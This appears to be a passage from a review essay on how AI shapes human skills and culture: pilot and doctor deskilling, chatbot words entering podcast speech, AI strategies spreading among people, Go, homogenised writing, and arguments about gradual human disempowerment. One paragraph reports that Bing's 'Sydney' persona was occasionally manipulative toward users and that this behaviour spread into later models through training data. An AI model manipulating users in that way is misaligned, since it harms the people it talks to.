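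Airlines have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) as evidence that too much automation weakens manual skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann had airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

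In 2013, the US aviation regulator advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. It has since required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres manually in training. Haslbeck and Hoermann's simulator results support the reasoning behind these measures, because they suggest that practice maintains manual flying skill. But the study compared pilots with different jobs rather than giving some pilots extra practice, so it didn't test the measures directly. A direct test would give extra manual flying sessions to some pilots, chosen at random, and then see how all the pilots handle an unexpected failure in a simulator some months later.

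In one letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose regular sessions without AI for trainees. In the other, van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off" periods for all staff, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without the software. Nobody seems to have tested whether these measures preserve detection skills.

The Polish centres had already tried part of this remedy unintentionally. Their doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, and detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, working without it part of the time is not enough by itself. Separate records of each doctor's results with and without AI might work better, because a doctor who sees that she finds fewer adenomas without AI has a reason to search more carefully. A hospital could test this by giving these records to a random half of its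 doctors.

Practice without AI may be hard to enforce outside a cockpit. In the first trial run of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, with stricter warnings, 25% of participants still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to make sure people followed the rule. A software company that set aside an afternoon a week for unaided programming would probably have the same problem, especially if it kept the usual deadlines.

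## Chatbot words and machine strategies in human culture

A junior developer who asks a chatbot instead of a senior colleague may pick up the chatbot's wording and repeat it to people who have never used a chatbot. If enough people do this, an AI system's influence could spread through a population and continue after the system has changed or disappeared. There is good evidence that people adopt words and strategies from machines, but much less evidence that this makes them lose control over their culture.

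### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the word "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts. This doesn't show that anyone's vocabulary changed, because researchers can paste in a sentence containing "delve" without ever saying the word. Speakers who read a talk from a script may also be reading pasted text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, then looked for them in unscripted podcasts.

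The latest version of their study covers English-language podcasts from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and used software trained on human ratings to filter out scripted conversations. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, researchers had several OpenAI models edit abstracts, emails, student essays and other human-written texts. Words that became much more common in the edited versions scored high, and "delve" ranked at or near the top.

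Language also changes for other reasons, so they built a comparison series for each word, called a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, with weights chosen so that the average follows the word's popularity closely before ChatGPT's release. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. For the share of episodes containing "delve", the gaps were:

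| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Mixed sample | 9% above | 35% below |

The plausible range for the 44% rise is 22% to 63%. Sports podcasts showed a slight decline in the first period. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 rose relative to their comparison series and eight fell. The rise was clear for 13 words, and the fall was clear for two. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no such increase.

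The software that detected scripted episodes was about 90% accurate, so some probably remained in the sample. If they made up a tenth of it and had once contained "delve" as often as the other episodes, they would have to contain the word more than five times as often as before to account for the 44% rise on their own. That increase would be large but possible, given how sharply the word's use rose in written abstracts.

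Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average after 2022, while their synonyms hardly changed. But "crucial" and "realm", which chatbots also favour, became rarer. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, a difference that could be due to chance. At 150 words a minute, the increase amounts to roughly one extra "delve" in 80 hours of conversation. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the changes.

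### Whether people keep the words

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its predicted level. By then, the word had become well known as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. If people had only stopped encountering the word, its use should have returned to roughly the predicted level. The further drop suggests that some people were avoiding it, and that people can resist this kind of influence once they notice it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their predicted levels, perhaps because fewer people associate them with chatbots.

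Nobody seems to have intended any of this. Anderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots overuse such words because they are trained on human feedback.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each item, the chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

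This shows that people can carry a chatbot's words into speech without noticing, but only over a few minutes. The game may also explain part of the effect, because participants were describing the new pictures for a future player and so had some reason to keep using terms that had already worked. When they only had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. People adopt each other's words in conversation to a similar extent.

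Neither the podcasts nor the experiment shows words passing from one person to another. The podcast data don't record who uses ChatGPT, so a host who says "meticulous" may have picked it up from a chatbot, a guest or a book. In a computer simulation, Yakura and colleagues found that a well-connected source that never changes its preferred word can influence people who have no direct contact with it. It is still unknown whether this has happened with chatbots.

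### A strategy that outlived the machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, observed people passing strategies to one another. They paid 1,155 people to play an online game in which players make ten moves through a network and gain or lose points on each one. A player who avoids losses can score at most 2,000 points. A player who accepts three early losses of 50 points reaches moves worth 400 each and can score 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. People tend to avoid early losses, so they rarely find this route.

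The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The machines had trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while the people in that generation had time to practise on only six. No machines took part in later generations.

Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. She watched that player solve a network, copied the moves and then tried the same network herself. After doing this four times, she solved four new networks, and players in the next generation could learn from her solutions. Players knew that some of their predecessors might be machines but not which ones.

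In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that started with machines, at least one person in the second generation learned it, and people in nine of those populations still used it in the fifth generation. Every network was new to the player, so people had to learn a general rule instead of a list of moves. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of the players in the populations that started with machines could describe the rule in writing.

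Even so, six of the 15 populations lost the strategy within three generations. If populations kept losing it at the same rate, 0.6⁵, or about 8%, would still have it after 15 generations. Real communities are much larger than eight people, so it is less likely that everyone who knows a skill will fail to pass it on.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's strategy to survive among people. It must be non-trivial, or people would find it themselves. People must be able to learn it and teach it to others. It must also have an advantage that they can recognise. In pilot studies, people discovered simple strategies without machines and couldn't learn ones that required long, precise sequences of moves. In simulations, strategies died out when random variation in scores hid which players were doing well.

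The experiment met the third condition unusually well, because everyone saw their predecessors' average scores before choosing whom to copy. By contrast, a manager who adopts a chatbot's plan may not know for years whether it was better than her own. Words such as "meticulous" can spread without meeting the third condition, because using them doesn't improve anyone's results.

A machine can also be very useful without teaching people its method, in which case they have to keep using the machine. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, hasn't yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold, according to Brinkmann and colleagues.

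### What Go players learned from AI

The board game Go provides a test outside the laboratory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, with moves that surprised professionals. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used another program, KataGo, to estimate how much worse each move was than KataGo's best choice.

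The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose substantially after 2016. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues found evidence that players did more than memorise the software's moves. Quality improved even in the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to moves that KataGo wouldn't have chosen. It also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game had reached a position that players couldn't have memorised.

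This influence improves skill. Professionals play tournament games without the software, though many train with it, so their tournament moves show what they can do unaided. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that players benefit from seeing the software's reasoning as well as its moves. A student who copies a chatbot's answer gets no such explanation and doesn't have to use the answer later against an opponent.

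*Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), cites research by Beheim that compared recent openings with four centuries of recorded games. Over that longer period, AI's disruption of style looks modest and short-lived.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) report a more lasting change. They measured "strategic tension", or how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its old level.

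The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were much weaker. Beginners' games also have more tension than masters' games, so higher tension doesn't mean better play. The evidence shows that professionals now play more complex positions than they used to, which doesn't establish the title's claim that AI taught people to handle complexity.

### Writers who sound more alike

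Good strategies can also reduce variety if everyone adopts the same ones. *Who Benefits from AI* (2024) reports that players on a chess platform who had received more AI feedback chose less varied openings as a group. This may do little harm to a chess player, but in writing, differences between people often carry meaning.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. Some writers, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that suggested up to ten words at a time. The researchers did not instruct it to favour either culture.

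The researchers scored the similarity of the texts on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without the assistant to 0.54 with it. With the assistant, Indians' writing moved closer to that of unaided Americans than Americans' writing moved to that of unaided Indians, though both shifts were small.

The researchers also trained software to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when writers had the assistant, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. Indians made up 55% of the writers who had the assistant, so 60% is little better than guessing "India" every time. The emails weren't about food or festivals, so the writers' style must have changed as well as their subjects. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the change, since the assistant didn't reduce Indians' errors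 more than Americans'.

Some of the differences are easy to see. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. A text written with the assistant also mentioned lamps, but called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth". There is weaker evidence that people changed their preferences. The assistant always suggested Christmas first, but a similar share of Indians chose Christmas with its help (five of 36) as without it (three of 24).

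About half of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays came from the assistant, so it isn't surprising that their essays became more like other people's. As with scripted talks, the assistant could have changed the text without changing the writer. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask anyone to write unaided afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the style lasts. Their significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the same few dozen people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

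Working with AI doesn't always make people's ideas more alike. Youngblood and colleagues distinguish the novelty of a single work from diversity, which is how much works differ from one another. In one experiment, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas developed with ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with others, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". These people worked separately, but when people and AI systems took turns rewriting each other's stories, the mixed groups eventually produced more varied stories than groups of only people or only AI systems. The AI systems added new material, and the people preserved what was already there.

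### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines take over human roles, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

In their account, ideas and practices have always needed people to spread them. A useful recipe or way of settling disputes spreads partly because it helps the communities that use it. A destructive ideology can also spread, but if it ruins its followers, it eventually runs out of people to pass it on. This has limited how harmful culture can become. Printing presses and cameras didn't remove the limit, because people still decided what to print or film. AI systems can create cultural material, pass it to other AI systems and choose what people see, so harmful material might keep spreading even if it ruined the people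 exposed to it.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and occasionally manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, newspapers reported on them, and these texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually train or instruct their chatbots to avoid such behaviour. People also did most of the spreading, because Sydney fascinated them.

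In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) uses the title phrase for a process in which AI systems gradually displace the ways communities create, select, pass on and dispute their culture, until that culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't recognise what has happened. Sahoo describes three ways this could happen: machines make most of what people read and watch, decide what reaches them, and replace the friends and mentors with whom they work out their values.

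Machine production of culture has begun in publishing. Youngblood and colleagues cite an estimate that books written with AI assistance rose from almost none in 2022 to more than half of new releases in 2025. Average quality fell, but there were more moderately good books, so the estimated benefit to readers rose by about 7%. Machine production alone therefore isn't evidence that culture has stopped serving people.

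Sahoo thinks cultural disempowerment is especially dangerous because it is hard for the people affected to recognize. People notice when they lose a job, but someone whose values have changed judges the change by her new values. This difficulty is real, but the theory becomes hard to test if both complaints and the absence of complaints can count as evidence for it. Sahoo also states as fact that recommender systems have shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies, but cites only a work from 2014.

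To detect memetic capture, Sahoo proposes an index of human influence:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The first term is the share of widely consumed works made by people, and the second is the share of distribution decisions made by people. The third measures how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and the fourth measures the variety of what AI systems produce and recommend. Citizens' assemblies would help set the weights, which add up to 1, and regulators would start a review if any term fell sharply. Such an index could reveal a trend, but it measures who makes and chooses culture, not whether culture is good for people. For example, a machine-written textbook would lower the first term even if it helped millions of pupils.

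### Choice, old harms and weak signals

People still choose much of what they adopt. Most players in the network game copied whoever had the highest score, and podcast speakers seem to have dropped "delve" when it became embarrassing. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can steer culture deliberately through education, criticism and moderation. But choosing doesn't always protect people from influence. Writers in the Agarwal experiment rejected 88% of the assistant's suggestions, yet it still supplied a large part of their text. People's own choices can also reduce variety. Youngblood and colleagues report that users of Artbreeder, a site for remixing AI-generated images, tended to build on simpler and less original pictures.

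Culture also harmed people long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide, so culture's dependence on humans to spread it has never protected them well. This protection is especially weak when the harm comes late. Smoking spread around the world although it kills many smokers, because they usually live long enough to pass on the habit. AI could still make this worse by spreading harmful ideas faster or keeping them in circulation after people would have abandoned them.

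*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even with that progress, Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if machines pass on culture without depending on people's approval. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings still depend on that approval, although it is a poor guide to what is good for users.

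Changes in vocabulary are weak evidence of lost agency. Someone who says "meticulous" instead of "careful" can hold the same opinions and make the same decisions as before. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more important associations and ways of thinking might also spread unnoticed, but their study doesn't test this. Such effects may also become harder to measure. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that AI models are getting better at describing culture but worse at predicting how it will change, because they are now changing it.

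Researchers could adapt the network game to test the central claim that culture is safer when it depends on people to spread. Machines in the first generation would demonstrate a strategy with a high visible score and a hidden cost, such as a deduction from players' pay that they discover only at the end. After that, only people would pass the strategy on in some populations, while in others machines would keep demonstrating it in every generation. The claim would be supported if players dropped the strategy in the first group but kept returning to it in the second.
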